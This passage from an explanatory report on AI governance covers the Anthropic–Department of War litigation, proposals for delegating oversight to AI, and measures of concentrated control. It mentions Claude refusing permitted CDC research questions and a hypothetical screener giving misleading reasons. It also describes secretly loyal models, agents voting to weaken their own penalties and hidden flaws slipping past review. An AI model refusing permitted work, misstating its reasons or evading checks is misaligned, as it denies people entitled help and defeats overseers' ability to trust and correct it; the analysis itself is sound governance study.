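| EU, high-risk systems | Parliament and Council, with detail from the Commission and standards organisations | National market surveillance authorities | National courts | Usually the provider itself, sometimes a notified body |
| EU, general-purpose models | Parliament and Council, with guidelines from the Commission | The Commission, through the AI Office | EU courts | The AI Office or experts it appoints |
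| US accord | The signatory companies | Each company | Nobody outside the company | An auditor each company hires |
| US state laws | State legislatures | In California, the Attorney General | Courts | In Illinois, an independent auditor every year from 2028 |
| Anthropic | Management and board | Management | The board, part of which the Trust elects | Internal teams and invited evaluators |
| OpenAI | Management and board | Management | The Safety and Security Committee, for releases | Internal teams and invited evaluators |

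Only the EU rows include a public body with express power to take a model or system off the market. The US government has a great deal of influence over AI companies, but much of it comes from being a very large customer.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's usage policy barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department did not then see these limits as a security risk, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility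 clearance while they were in force.

The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it might never have found out if the department had broken the policy. It also could not alter or shut down a model the department was already running. In Baum and Laux's terms, it was neither a gate nor a switch for any military decision.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

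The government objected mainly on democratic grounds. Hegseth argued that the President and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, and accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, added a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. That arrangement would indeed make the department wait for the company's approval, which no army could accept in the middle of an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. Michael also warned that the company might alter or disable the model during a conflict.

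Anthropic gave two reasons. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. The company also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

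The democratic argument is strong but limited. Voters did not choose Amodei, and a company's values can change with its owners. But a supplier that declines to sell a service for some purpose does not command anyone, and the department told Anthropic that it had many other vendors. The refusal would be closer to a veto if all capable suppliers insisted on the same terms. The "all lawful uses" formula also gives the executive considerable discretion, since its own lawyers will often be the first to decide what is lawful, and in classified work perhaps no one else will review their decision.

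At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. He might instead treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February the President told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

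Hegseth had written the rule on contract terms, judged that a company that rejected it was a security risk, and set the penalty. This was a small-scale example of the combination of powers that Montesquieu feared. Congress had foreseen some of the danger, and the statute required Hegseth to consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and explain his decision to congressional committees. He sent letters to Congress, but nothing in them or the rest of the record showed what less intrusive measures the department had considered.

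#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism, denied it a hearing before punishing it, and gone beyond the statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The department gave its reasons in a four-page memo, written one business day after Hegseth announced the result. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access models already in use. Judge Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal. That email is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. She cancelled the designation and, as National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a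 Blank Check"* (2026) reports, made her earlier temporary injunction permanent.

Anthropic lost only one major claim, which concerned the separation of powers. It argued that the President had no authority to order every agency to drop its products. Judge Lin replied that exceeding a statute does not by itself breach the Constitution, and that the company had argued the constitutional point only in passing. Anthropic succeeded on more ordinary grounds: free speech, the right to a hearing, and the requirement that an agency give genuine reasons.

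The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It was reviewing the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but thought it reasonable to fear that it would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted under the contract. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this statute also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

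The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had since fixed the problem. The majority also found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. In the California case, undisputed evidence showed that the department and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it. Testing may miss a well-hidden fault, so the concern has some basis. But it applies to every company that trains a model for the military, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

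Lawyers have mostly attributed the two results to the different statutes, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. The statutes' wording does explain much of the difference, but the courts also read the same events differently. Judge Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The Washington majority found that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not from its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also treated the department's failure to give notice and a chance to respond before the designation as harmless. Judge Lin thought the procedural errors in her case did matter, and her view is stronger because a hearing in February could have revealed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models before the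 government built its case on the assumption that it did.

For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic remains blocked, and the appeals ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from buying Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. On 20 November, while the petition was still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which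 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

Seventeen former national security officials have supported Anthropic's request. In a brief summarised in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation. The best-known signatories served under Democratic presidents, and the department would reply that it objects only to limits on its own lawful operations. Still, the ruling lets a department exclude a supplier because of restraints the supplier has built in, which is in tension with the accord that the President signed four days later. That accord asks companies to restrain their models and answer to their own boards for doing so.

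The two courts ruled only on whether the department could punish or exclude Anthropic for its refusal. They did not decide whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, a question Anthropic tried to settle by contract and the department by procurement policy. Congress could settle it by statute, which would bind the department and every supplier regardless of who runs them.

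## Which oversight powers can be delegated to AI systems

If Congress passed a statute on military AI, the statute would leave many details open, and Congress would probably delegate them to an agency. Legislatures do this routinely because they cannot settle every technical question themselves. The agency might then delegate some of its work to an AI system, so somebody has to decide which powers it may delegate and which must stay with people.

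### Advice, delegation and abdication

Delegation means handing a decision to another person or system within stated limits while remaining answerable for it. It differs from advice, where the adviser recommends and somebody else decides, and from abdication, where those responsible give the decision away without setting limits, checking the results or accepting blame for them.

The invented licensing agency could use its screener in any of these ways. It takes advice if an official reads the file and weighs the screener's recommendation. It delegates if it lets the screener renew licences for systems that have not changed since their last approval, checks a sample every month and takes responsibility for the mistakes. It abdicates if it lets the screener decide every application and responds to companies' complaints by saying that nobody can explain or change the result.

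As with SCHUFA's score, the formal arrangement can hide whether an official is taking advice from an AI system or letting it decide. An official who signs 1,000 recommendations without reading them has handed those decisions to the system, even if its output is formally only advice.

### What administrative law offers

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws lessons for AI governance from American administrative law, which governs public agencies. Congress creates an agency partly because it lacks the agency's expertise, so it cannot easily tell whether the agency is deciding well. The agency may also drift from its purpose, for instance because the industry it regulates gains influence over it. People who rely on an AI system face the same two problems. Caputo argues that AI governance can borrow the methods legislatures and courts have found for giving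 agencies real power while still restraining them. He presents these lessons as preliminary.

Congress must give an agency an *intelligible principle*, a standard to guide its choices. The Supreme Court set this test in 1928, when it upheld a law that let the President adjust tariffs to equalise production costs at home and abroad. An equivalent instruction to the screener would be "recommend refusal if the applicant has not tested the system on the groups it will affect", rather than "recommend safe systems". But courts have applied the test leniently. They accepted an instruction to regulate broadcasting in the public interest, and in the ninety years after 1935 the Supreme Court struck down no federal statute for lacking an intelligible principle. Officials can interpret a vague phrase using training and experience they share with the people who wrote it. A model may interpret it differently,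 so its instructions should be more specific than those that courts accept from Congress.

Congress must explicitly authorise an agency to decide *major questions*, which are those of great economic or political significance. In 2000 the Court refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco under its general power over drugs and medical devices. Caputo suggests that some powers over AI, such as setting critical risk thresholds and governing the military's use of autonomous AI, might likewise be too important to delegate freely. Humans would exercise these powers themselves or leave them to AI only under close instruction. Judges decide case by case what counts as major, and a model cannot be relied on to identify such questions. The licensing agency would do better to list the kinds of system that its screener may handle and send everything else to an official. Otherwise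 a screener built for hiring software might assess an application for targeting software.

An agency must also defend a decision with the reasons it had at the time, and its lawyers may not add new ones in court. In *hard-look review*, judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and alternatives, and whether its explanation connects them to the decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected a federal agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency doubted that the automatic belts would work but had not considered requiring airbags alone. The judges could see this gap without expertise in engineering. Someone reviewing the screener could do the same if the system records its reasons and evidence when it makes the recommendation. If the agency asks for reasons only after an appeal arrives, the model will write a new explanation,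 which may be more persuasive but less accurate.

Before making a rule, an agency usually publishes a draft, invites public comment and responds to the important points. Caputo values this process because it makes the rule more legitimate and because the people affected often know things the agency does not. In 1977 an appeals court refused to enforce a federal rule on smoking fish, partly because the agency had not answered objections that the required heat would make smoked whitefish unsellable. Caputo wants AI systems that make governance decisions to consider and address human comments too. But a reply means less when it comes from a model, because a model can answer 5,000 comments without changing the draft and without the agency having paid anyone to read them. A better test would be to check which comments changed the rule and have a person read a sample of the rest.

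### Risk thresholds, red-teaming and computing power

Caputo applies these lessons to decisions that AI companies already make. One is where to set the risk threshold, the point at which a model needs a comprehensive safety evaluation. He thinks an AI system could do the research and propose a threshold if it had clear guidance and followed a set procedure, and that an accountable human might still accept or reject the proposal. This is compatible with his suggestion that critical risk thresholds may be too important to delegate, because a system that only proposes a threshold is giving advice.

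When an AI system helps set the threshold for running an evaluation, the accountable person still needs a real choice. Suppose a low threshold would mean forty evaluations a year and one missed danger per decade, while a high threshold would mean ten evaluations a year and four missed dangers per decade. The system may be good at estimating these numbers, but the accountable person has to weigh safety against money and judge whether to run thirty more evaluations a year to avoid missing three dangers per decade. She can do this only if the system shows her both options instead of a single recommended figure.

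Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Companies have limited staff for it, and Caputo thinks an AI system may be better than people at working out where the risks lie. He would require the system to explain how it allocates testing and would keep human sign-off for very large shifts. The sign-off rule also needs a cumulative limit. If a company has 1,000 testing hours a month and requires sign-off for any shift above 100, the system could move 50 hours away from biological risks each month, for a total of 400 in eight months, without anyone's approval. The system might also share the tested model's blind spots and direct testers away from them. To guard against this, the company could let people assign a fixed share of the hours without consulting the system.

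The allocation of computing power affects individual users more directly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT already use software called a router to decide how much computing power a request gets. Caputo thinks access to computing power may one day be essential to modern life, and that users may then need enforceable rights like those of people who receive public benefits. He cites *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court weighed what a person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interests, including cost. By that test, a user who gets a slightly weaker answer needs little or no procedure, but someone who loses access to a system her job depends on should get an explanation and an appeal to a human.

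### Where the analogy is weak

All of these examples come from inside AI companies. A judge can cancel an agency's decision and Congress can rewrite the agency's mandate, but no outside body has similar power over a company's testing budget. Caputo's procedures could still catch mistakes inside a company, but they would amount to separation of duties rather than separation of powers.

Agencies also have reasons to behave that a model lacks, because people can sue them, Congress can cut their budgets and managers can dismiss their staff. A claimant can sometimes sue the organisation that uses a model, and engineers can retrain or replace the model, but these threats work only if a particular person is responsible for it.

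A harder problem is that a model's stated reasons may not be the causes of its output. Human officials give false reasons too. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the record showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question before he had that justification. A model may leave no such record. If the screener favours long test reports, it may recommend a padded application with thorough testing as the stated reason. A reviewer would find relevant evidence in the file and a sensible link between that evidence and the recommendation, and would let the recommendation stand.

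Caputo hopes that newer techniques could eventually give people more insight into AI decisions than courts have into agencies. He mentions interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, and monitoring of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. One paper he cites calls such monitoring a "fragile opportunity" in its title. Reviewers can also rerun a model's decision with one detail changed, which no court can do with an agency. If the recommendation flips when they halve the length of an application without removing any test result, then length affected the recommendation, whatever reasons the screener gave.

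American courts have also become less willing to defer to agencies. Under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Caputo takes the ruling to mean that deference had given agencies too much autonomy with too little oversight. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) explains that the Court held that *Chevron* violated the Administrative Procedure Act and told judges to use their own judgement about what statutes mean. This ground matters for AI because it applies even to an agency with excellent judgement.

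The Supreme Court also recalled that judges in the 1930s and 1940s often accepted an agency's findings of fact if evidence supported them, but decided questions of law themselves. They gave the agency's legal views weight according to how thorough, consistent and well reasoned those views were. The licensing agency could divide its work in a similar way. The screener might decide, subject to spot checks, whether a test report includes results for older applicants. It should not decide what "adequate testing" means or which applications it may decide, because a delegate with final say over the limits of its own authority could expand that authority.

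### AgentCity

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a different division of powers, in which AI agents legislate, fixed software executes and humans adjudicate. The proposal is meant for a future internet where agents owned by different people and companies hire one another, and no single owner can inspect the whole arrangement. In one example, a job links 50 small programs with an average of three connections each. An auditor who spent five minutes on each of the 150 connections would need 12.5 hours, which is longer than most such jobs would last.

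Their solution is to have agents make their rules in the form of smart contracts. These are programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that participants cannot secretly alter. People may not be able to tell why an agent voted for a rule, but they can read the rule. The contracts form three tiers:

- Foundational contracts set the purpose of the system, its hard limits and the terms on which agents take part. Humans write them and agents cannot change them.
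- Meta-contracts set the procedures for making rules, doing the work and judging disputes. In the current design humans write these too.
- Operational contracts divide up a particular job and set its budget, deadline and quality standard. Agents make these by vote.

To pass an operational contract, an agent needs at least five sponsors for its proposal. The agents discuss it for up to three rounds and then rank the options, and at least 60% of the agents must take part. The option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons goes to an automatic check, which blocks it if, for example, it exceeds the budget. The agents' "legislation" is therefore more limited than the word suggests. In the licensing agency, they would draw up work plans, while humans kept control of the licensing rules and the procedure for changing them.

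Humans also set the parameters that determine how the system judges its agents, such as minimum deposits, voting quorums and the thresholds for stopping work. One such parameter is *λ*, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much each task changes an agent's reputation. After each task, the agent's new reputation is *λ* × (old reputation) + (1 − *λ*) × (latest score). An agent starts at 0.5. If it scores zero on its first task, its reputation drops to 0.4 when *λ* is 0.8, but only to 0.495 when *λ* is 0.99. Agents that could vote on *λ* could therefore raise it until bad work barely lowered their reputations.

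The system stops suspicious work without waiting for a person. Two independent scorers compare an agent's behaviour with its usual pattern, and a large enough deviation triggers a freeze. Only a human can then let the work resume or confirm that it has failed. Like an emergency suspension of a licence, a freeze is fast and a human can undo it, but someone has to examine each one. Ruan and Zhang assume a false-alarm rate of 2.28%, so 1,000 harmless tasks would produce about 23 freezes.

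The humans who do this sit on an Override Panel of at least five members, which can freeze or unfreeze work, punish agents' owners and amend the constitution. Ruan and Zhang's design bars members with a conflict of interest and lets a two-thirds majority penalise a member. However, it separates agents from their judges much better than it separates the judges from the highest rule-makers, because the panel judges disputes under a constitution that it can rewrite. Separation of powers is supposed to prevent this combination.

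The label "executing" can also mislead, because AI agents bid for tasks and carry them out, while that software controls when they may proceed and records what they did. The design uses four other AI agents as clerks and assumes they are trustworthy. One of these, the Codifier, turns approved proposals into contracts. Ruan and Zhang estimate that if an attacker controlled both the Codifier and the program it uses to produce code, a hidden flaw would have a 50–70% chance of passing every check, including human review. They concede that adjudicators with a computer science degree and ten hours' training would not be qualified to find such flaws. Such a panel may therefore have final authority over a contract without understanding what the contract does.

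Punishment depends on money that agents deposit in advance. Ruan and Zhang calculate that, at the prototype's settings, the penalty deters cheating only if an agent would gain less than about ten cents from it. For a job worth $100,000, their model requires a deposit of roughly $376,000, which would exclude most participants.

### A protocol without results

Ruan and Zhang have pre-registered an experiment, publishing their predictions and the results that would refute them before collecting data. One part runs 200 agents for 200 rounds under four forms of governance, from no rules to the full design, with ten repetitions of each. Another part compares no rules with the full design in groups of 50 to 1,000 agents. The population is 60% cooperative agents, 25% self-interested and 15% adversarial. Halfway through, the researchers add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 with high reputations and declare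 one completed piece of work a failure. They predict that agents under the full design will complete more than 80% of the project's milestones, and agents without rules fewer than 40%.

They have published the protocol but no results. They state that the experiments are in progress and that all their claims are hypotheses. A pilot with five agents showed only that the set-up was feasible.

Even good results would not settle the main questions about delegation. No version of the experiment has software enforce the same kind of contracts when humans write them, so it cannot show whether agents make better rules than people do. The full design adds financial incentives and adjudication in the same step, so the effect of adjudication alone would be hard to isolate. The experiment also simulates adjudicators with fixed decision rules, which will make them look more consistent than people are.

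Ruan and Zhang also have an interest in the outcome. Both work for the NetX Foundation, and NetX's *III. The Big Idea* promotes the same three-way separation as the constitution of its own system. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Ruan (2026) builds an economy of agents on this model and uses a digital token called $NETX to coordinate it. Disputes in this economy go to a "Judicial DAO", an online organisation whose members govern it through rules on a blockchain. Ruan acknowledges that more work is needed on when participants would have reason to accept its decisions as legitimate. Ruan and Zhang's interest is a good reason to have someone else run the test, though it doesn't make the design wrong.

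A separate simulation offers a little evidence on how AI agents vote. Fortune (2026) reported that agents running on Claude cast 98% of their votes in favor across 58 proposals, while those running on Gemini or Grok agreed about 55–85% of the time. A mixture of models produced the most disagreement and real debate. The proposals may have been good, so near-unanimity does not prove that the agents voted without judging them. But many copies of one model could easily cast many votes that reflect a single opinion, and sponsor and quorum requirements would not reveal this.

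### Which powers should stay human

Caputo and AgentCity agree more than their starting points suggest. Both would let AI systems fill in details within limits that people set.

| Function | Caputo | AgentCity |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limits | Humans, or AI under close human instruction for the most important questions | Humans, through the foundational contracts and meta-contracts |
| Making detailed rules | AI may propose or decide under a clear principle, with public comment | AI agents vote on operational contracts |
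| Execution | AI may allocate resources, with human sign-off on very large shifts | AI agents do the work under the control of fixed software |
| Adjudication | Affected people need fair procedures, but he does not say who should judge | A human panel |
| Audit | Reviewers examine reasons and procedures, with technical tools to help | Software monitors and keeps records, which humans can inspect |

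One reason to reserve rule-making for humans is that legislatures may lack the authority to delegate it. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that the people give a legislature power "to make laws, and not to make legislators", so it may not pass that power to anyone else. On this view, even an AI system that wrote better laws would lack the right to make them. A more practical reason is that a mistaken rule affects every case it covers, rather than the single case affected by a mistaken decision.

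The case against strict reservation is that it would waste expertise. Caputo points out that Congress would have to rebuild itself entirely to do agencies' work, and would stop being a representative legislature in the process. Human rule-makers who are too slow or poorly informed also cause harm, for instance by leaving an obsolete safety threshold in force. These objections are convincing for technical detail but much weaker for deciding what a rule is for and how much risk it should accept, because those decisions don't require an AI system's speed or technical knowledge.

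Whether to delegate adjudication is harder to decide. A person who loses a case may need a judge who can see that a rule has produced a bad result in circumstances nobody foresaw, and who can be held accountable for the decision. If the AI judge runs on the same model as the AI decision-maker, an appeal may only repeat the original mistake. But human judges are slow and inconsistent, and an automated check has outperformed human approvers in at least one comparison. Where only the applicant has a stake, as with many welfare benefits, an oversight body could let an AI system grant appeals and require a human to confirm any refusal. This would not work for AI licences, because a wrong approval can harm the public as much as a wrong refusal harms the company.

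The strongest candidates for powers that must not be delegated are those that control the delegation itself: setting an AI system's mandate, interpreting its limits when they are disputed, lifting a safety freeze and withdrawing the system's authority. If the screener held these powers, every other limit on it would work only if the screener complied with it. The licensing agency could let the screener handle most renewals and still keep all four powers, if its officials know enough about the screener to use them.

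## Detecting concentration of control in one person or one system

The licensing agency could reserve the four powers over delegation for humans and still give them all to one commissioner. Control is concentrated when one person, body or AI system can decide outcomes that others cannot block. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, so an oversight body needs ways to detect it.

### Control, market share, influence and workload

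In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Control is the part of power that matters most to an oversight body, because it concerns specific outcomes and whether anybody could stop them.

Control is different from market share, influence and workload. A company may sell 80% of all AI screeners, but each agency may be free to ignore its product. An adviser whose memos the commissioner usually follows has influence only until the commissioner stops following them. A screener may read all 1,000 applications, but it does not decide any of them if officials genuinely reconsider its recommendations. By contrast, a technician who never reads an application but holds the only password for changing the screener's pass mark has a great deal of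 control.

The power to block is also weaker than the power to settle. A tribunal that can veto every licence cannot issue one.

### Staff who can refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse the orders, delay them or tell others about them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways.

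- **Open loyalty.** Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them alone. This could happen without a plot. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which prevails when they conflict.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company who had replaced its engineers with AI could order that workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and no other human would know.
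- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, to develop weapons or to break into military systems.

The argument depends on AI outperforming top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and cyber offence. The parts about open and secret loyalty also depend on governments or armies using such systems in important roles. The argument does not depend on AI escaping human control, because a perfectly obedient system could obey the wrong person.

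Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* describes checks that the United States could lose. The law protects federal employees who refuse to break it, and a later administration may prosecute those who do break it. Employees also have moral and political commitments. Their leaks and complaints helped expose the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. AI systems have none of these motives by default, and their designers will want them to keep government secrets. AI systems may also act too quickly for a court to intervene.

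*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) applies this reasoning to the presidency. Under the unitary executive theory, the US Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. Rozenshtein argues that the main limit on such control has been practical, because one person cannot direct nearly three million employees, who may misread an instruction, stall it or never learn what the President wants.

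He thinks AI could become the President's "cognitive proxy" throughout the government. Engineers would train a model on the President's speeches, orders and posts, and agencies would use it to check every memo and recommendation. A president now has time for perhaps thirty major issues, but the proxy could supply a presidential view on every wetlands permit and organic labeling rule.

Rozenshtein says this does not require superintelligence. He also describes four other ways AI could expand what a president can do. It could justify lasting emergency powers, make it possible to enforce every law against everybody, flood the public with government messages, and hide fast military decisions behind secrecy and technical obscurity. The proxy would make all four more dangerous because one person could direct them together.

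His best current example is from 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body, used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email about their future. This shows an executive branch using AI to monitor its staff, which falls well short of using AI to make decisions on their behalf.

The proxy might also shift control from the President to a small, unelected technical staff. It would predict what the President wants, and Rozenshtein suggests keeping it accurate by having the President check a few of its decisions. If it made 100,000 decisions a month and the President checked 20, the staff who chose the training data and adjusted the model would shape nearly all the others.

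### The case for a coherent executive

Voters elect a president partly to change what the government does, but unelected officials can stall those changes. Lawfare accepts that helping a president carry out a policy agenda has significant benefits, and that reasonable people disagree about how much bureaucratic friction is desirable. Rozenshtein expects AI to bring faster services and less bias, but asks whether friction and expert dissent help prevent tyranny.

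Employees' ability to delay or refuse orders is an unreliable safeguard. They may delay good orders as well as bad ones, and lawyers' warnings did not stop Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme. Employees are more likely to resist a coup, since many of them would have to take a large personal risk at the same moment. This suggests continuing to rely on people who can refuse for a short list of acts, such as using force against citizens, defying a court or dismissing an auditor. A government could then automate benefit claims without making a coup easier.

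AI systems used as staff need not obey every order either. Forethought wants developers to train models to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. Models can already refuse some tasks, and that possibility counted against Anthropic in its appeal case. But in a civil service many people each decide whether to refuse, while a company that trains a model decides for every copy at once. A model's refusal is therefore a check on the government that also gives the developer more control.

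Another objection is that the remedy has its own risks. Forethought recommends sharing powerful AI among several independent parties, so that no small group has it alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that if access is wide, it may not be possible for anyone to monitor dangerous capabilities, and concludes that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that if a single misaligned frontier system could cause a catastrophe, the spread of such systems is alarming.

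That paper also suggests that concentration of capability may be temporary in fields where performance has a ceiling. Developers with less money eventually catch up with the leaders there, although the gap may widen first. Heavy investment can buy a lasting lead in fields without a ceiling.

The risk that the most dangerous capabilities will spread is a good reason to limit who can obtain them, but not a good reason to let one person direct them. A government could keep a model in a single secure building and still require officials from two institutions to approve its most consequential uses.

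### Measuring shares

The simplest measures treat control as something that comes in shares. The best known is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of everybody's shares:

HHI = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²

Here *p*₁ is the first actor's share, *p*₂ the second's, and so on, and the shares add up to 1. Squaring gives large shares extra weight. Suppose five companies supply AI screeners to public agencies, with shares of 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10%. The index is 0.36 + (4 × 0.01) = 0.40. If each company had 20%, it would be 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index, so the first market is as concentrated as one with 2.5 equal-sized companies.

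The top-*k* share is simpler still: it is the combined share of the *k* largest actors. In the unequal market, the top two suppliers have 70%. They would also have 70% if each had 35%, but then no single supplier would dominate, and the HHI would be only 0.275. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, note that the choice of *k* is arbitrary and can change the result.

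These measures show that the AI industry is concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. That share alone puts the market's HHI at 0.69 or more. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined business relationships between organisations from December 2022 to June 2026. It measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all actors are equal, to 1, when one has everything. The whole network scored 0.835, and even the least unequal part, the supply of data, scored 0.764. But the Gini coefficient can miss concentration, because a market with two equal suppliers scores 0 even though an agency there has only one alternative if its supplier turns it away.

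Shares also reveal little about why an actor is large or what it can do with its position. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power. It is an even less reliable measure of control. For example, Nvidia can refuse to sell a chip, but it does not decide which benefit claims a system running on that chip will reject.

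### Measuring votes

Where people decide by voting, the Banzhaf index comes closer to measuring control. It counts how often each voter is critical, which means that a winning group would lose if that voter left. Let *η*ᵢ be the number of groups in which voter *i* is critical. The index then has two forms:

- Raw index: *β*ᵢ = *η*ᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of voters.
- Normalised index: *β*ᵢ′ = *η*ᵢ / (the sum of *η* over all voters).

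In a hypothetical joint AI regulator, ministries A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. The winning groups are A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is critical in all three groups, because none of them could win without it. B and C are each critical only when paired with A. That makes five critical positions, so the normalised Banzhaf index gives A 3/5 of the power and B and C 1/5 each, even though B has 49 times as many votes as C.

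The raw index scores for A, B and C are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. A's vote determines the result in three of the four ways B and C might vote, assuming all four are equally likely. None of the three can pass anything alone, but A can block everything.

The voting rule can matter more than the shares. If the five companies in the earlier example sat on a standards committee and had votes in proportion to their market shares, the HHI would be 0.40 under any voting rule, but their power would vary greatly from one rule to another.

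| Votes needed out of 100 | Power of the member with 60 | Power of each member with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 0 |
| 67 | 15/19, or about 79% | 1/19, or about 5% |
| 100 | 1/5, or 20% | 1/5, or 20% |

With a simple majority, the largest company controls the committee, and the other companies' votes cannot change the result. Requiring 67 votes gives the others a joint veto without changing any company's share.

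The index treats every possible combination of votes as equally likely, so it does not account for members who always vote together. The Shapley–Shubik index is instead based on the order in which voters join a group, and would give the three ministries 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Abeltino and colleagues warn that such indices were designed for isolated votes. The indices also do not show who controls the voters.

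### Following the chain

Control often passes through other organisations. A woman who owns 51% of one company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, can appoint the boards of all three. Her indirect stake in the third is only about 13% (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51), and her name does not appear on its list of shareholders.

Investigators can trace a chain of ownership upwards from each company to the shareholder with enough votes to count as controlling it, commonly at least 20%, and continue until they reach someone whom nobody controls. This *ultimate control* method is clear, but its crude cut-off excludes a shareholder with 19% who wins every vote because the other owners are scattered and rarely take part.

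Other methods start from a shareholder and add up the value of everything that shareholder controls, directly or through other companies. If each of the three companies in the example is worth $100 million, the woman controls $300 million. Circular ownership can make this method count the same control twice, so later versions subtract the duplicated part. Abeltino and colleagues report that an earlier study of this kind found that 737 shareholders, about 0.6% of the total, controlled nearly 80% of the operating revenue of transnational corporations.

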